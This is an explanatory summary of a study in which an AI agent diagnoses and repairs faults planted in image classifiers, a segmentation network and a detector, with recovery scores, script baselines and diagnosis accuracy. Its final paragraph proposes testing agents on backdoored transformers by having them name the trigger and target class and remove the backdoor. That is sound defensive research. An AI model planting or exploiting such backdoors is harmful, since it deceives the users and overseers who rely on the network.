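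A request such as "move this species to the other class" has no correct explanation against which to check the agent's account. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, created one by damaging networks themselves. They used two ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16), a segmentation network and an object detector, and planted faults that can arise when someone moves a network to a new system:

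- **In the images:** reversed colour channels, inverted brightness or a 90-degree rotation.
- **In the stored weights:** flipped filters, channels in the wrong order, exchanged blocks, or batch-normalisation statistics reset to 0 and 1.
- **In the outputs:** class labels shifted by one position, or box coordinates in the wrong order.

An Opus 5.5 agent received the weights and a few hundred images, some of them labelled. It could read weights freely and run the network up to 50 times, but could not use gradients or look at an undamaged copy. Li and colleagues told it that a fault existed only in the first round of classification tests. From then on they told it that there might be none, one or several, and mixed in undamaged networks. The agent had to submit a verdict, a written diagnosis and an edit. The score was

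recovery = (score after edit − faulty score) / (original score − faulty score)

Recovery is the fraction of lost accuracy that an edit restores. If a fault lowers accuracy from 80% to 50% and the edit raises it to 77%, recovery is 0.9. Li and colleagues counted a network as repaired if recovery was at least 0.8. They also built a repair for every fault using their knowledge of its cause. Recovery with these repairs was at least 0.99 in all but one case, where it was 0.93, so every fault the agent failed to repair was repairable.

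The agent repaired 123 of 162 damaged networks and edited none of the 21 undamaged ones. It missed only 12 of the 162, so it did not leave the undamaged networks alone merely because it rarely reported faults. However, with only 21 undamaged networks, an agent that raised a false alarm 13% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of editing none of them. By contrast, the agents in *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a benchmark of 42 weight-reading and editing tasks, could not tell an impossible edit from a hard one.

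### Scripts as a baseline for the agent

Li and colleagues set four baselines before running the agent: a library of repair scripts, a procedure that tried every script and every ordered pair of scripts, fine-tuning on the labelled images, and a method that adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident. The agent did about as well as the scripts on faults that the library covered, and usually much better on other faults.

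After the main rounds, the researchers wrote a new script based on the faults and the agent's solutions. The script repaired 30 of 48 damaged segmentation and detection networks, and the agent repaired 33. Neither edited an undamaged network. A fixed list of hypotheses can therefore replace the agent once researchers know what kinds of fault to expect.

Li and colleagues then planted five new kinds of fault in the segmentation network, such as a layer with its signs reversed or filters shifted by one position. The agent repaired 15 of 15 networks, usually after about four runs, while the unchanged script repaired 4. They acknowledge that they chose faults the script did not cover, and that adding five hypotheses would have let it repair them. The result shows only that the agent did not need to know the possible faults in advance.

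### What the agent used to find faults

The study also tested one explanation of how the agent located faults. In ResNet-50, the agent could look for the first layer whose activation statistics no longer matched those stored by batch normalisation. ViT-B/16 stores no such statistics, and nine of the 12 missed faults were in that network. The other three were in the detector, whose stored statistics do not describe its own activations.

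Li and colleagues gave the agent activation statistics from an undamaged ViT-B/16. With the statistics, it repaired 8 of 12 faulty networks and missed none. Without them, it repaired 4 and missed 4. Only the statistics differed between the two conditions, so this is good evidence that the agent used them. Three scripts that used the same statistics repaired none of the 12 networks.

Agents diagnosed one fault in the detector from the weights alone. Li and colleagues had added 6 to the bias of the "background" class. For each training image, the gradient for the bias of class k is pₖ − 1 if k is the correct class and pₖ otherwise, where pₖ is the predicted probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore keeps the sum of the biases at its initial value, which is usually near zero. Two of the three agents noticed that the sum was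 6.03 and subtracted the excess from the background entry, without using any labels.

The agent's familiarity with public networks does not seem to explain much of its success. It repaired 8 of 9 faults in a segmentation network that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned privately, with its internal channels rearranged, compared with 9 of 9 in the public version. General knowledge of what such networks look like could still have helped.

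### Why a known fault is a better test than accuracy

Accuracy can recover without anyone identifying the fault. When Li and colleagues reversed the signs in one layer, fine-tuning without any diagnosis recovered a median of 0.91 of the lost score. In networks with both inverted images and a wrongly stored weight tensor, undoing the inversion alone recovered 0.92 to 0.97 of the lost score, so an agent could pass the threshold without finding the faulty tensor.

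Accuracy can also stay low after a correct diagnosis, so scoring diagnoses by accuracy would count some correct ones as failures. In all three damaged detectors, the agent recognised that the batch-normalisation statistics had been reset, but it did not have the training images used to compute the original values. Re-estimating the statistics recovered only 0.59 to 0.72 accuracy.

Li and colleagues had planted the faults, so they could judge the diagnosis separately from the repair. They did so before looking at the scores, and counted a diagnosis as correct if it named both the mechanism and its location.

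| Diagnosis | Damaged networks | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 124 | 115 |
| Partly correct | 25 | 8 |
| Wrong | 13 | 0 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because 12 of the 13 wrong diagnoses were missed faults, and an agent that finds no fault has nothing to repair. The contrast between correct and partly correct diagnoses is more informative, although simple faults may be easier both to diagnose and to undo. The coding assistant that ran the experiments, a language model, also judged the diagnoses. A second model, which was not given the scores or the first judgements, agreed on 154 of 156 diagnoses.

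The faults were also clean and artificial, with three examples per condition and only one agent model. They test whether an agent can tell how a network was damaged, not whether it knows what the network's units do. An agent can recognise flipped filters from their reversed pattern without knowing whether any of them detects wheels. Planted behaviour would be a closer test of interpretation. For example, the trigger and the attacker's chosen class are known in the backdoored transformers of Karayalçin and colleagues. Researchers could ask an agent to name both and remove the backdoor, then score its explanation separately from its edit. They could also include clean networks to measure false alarms.
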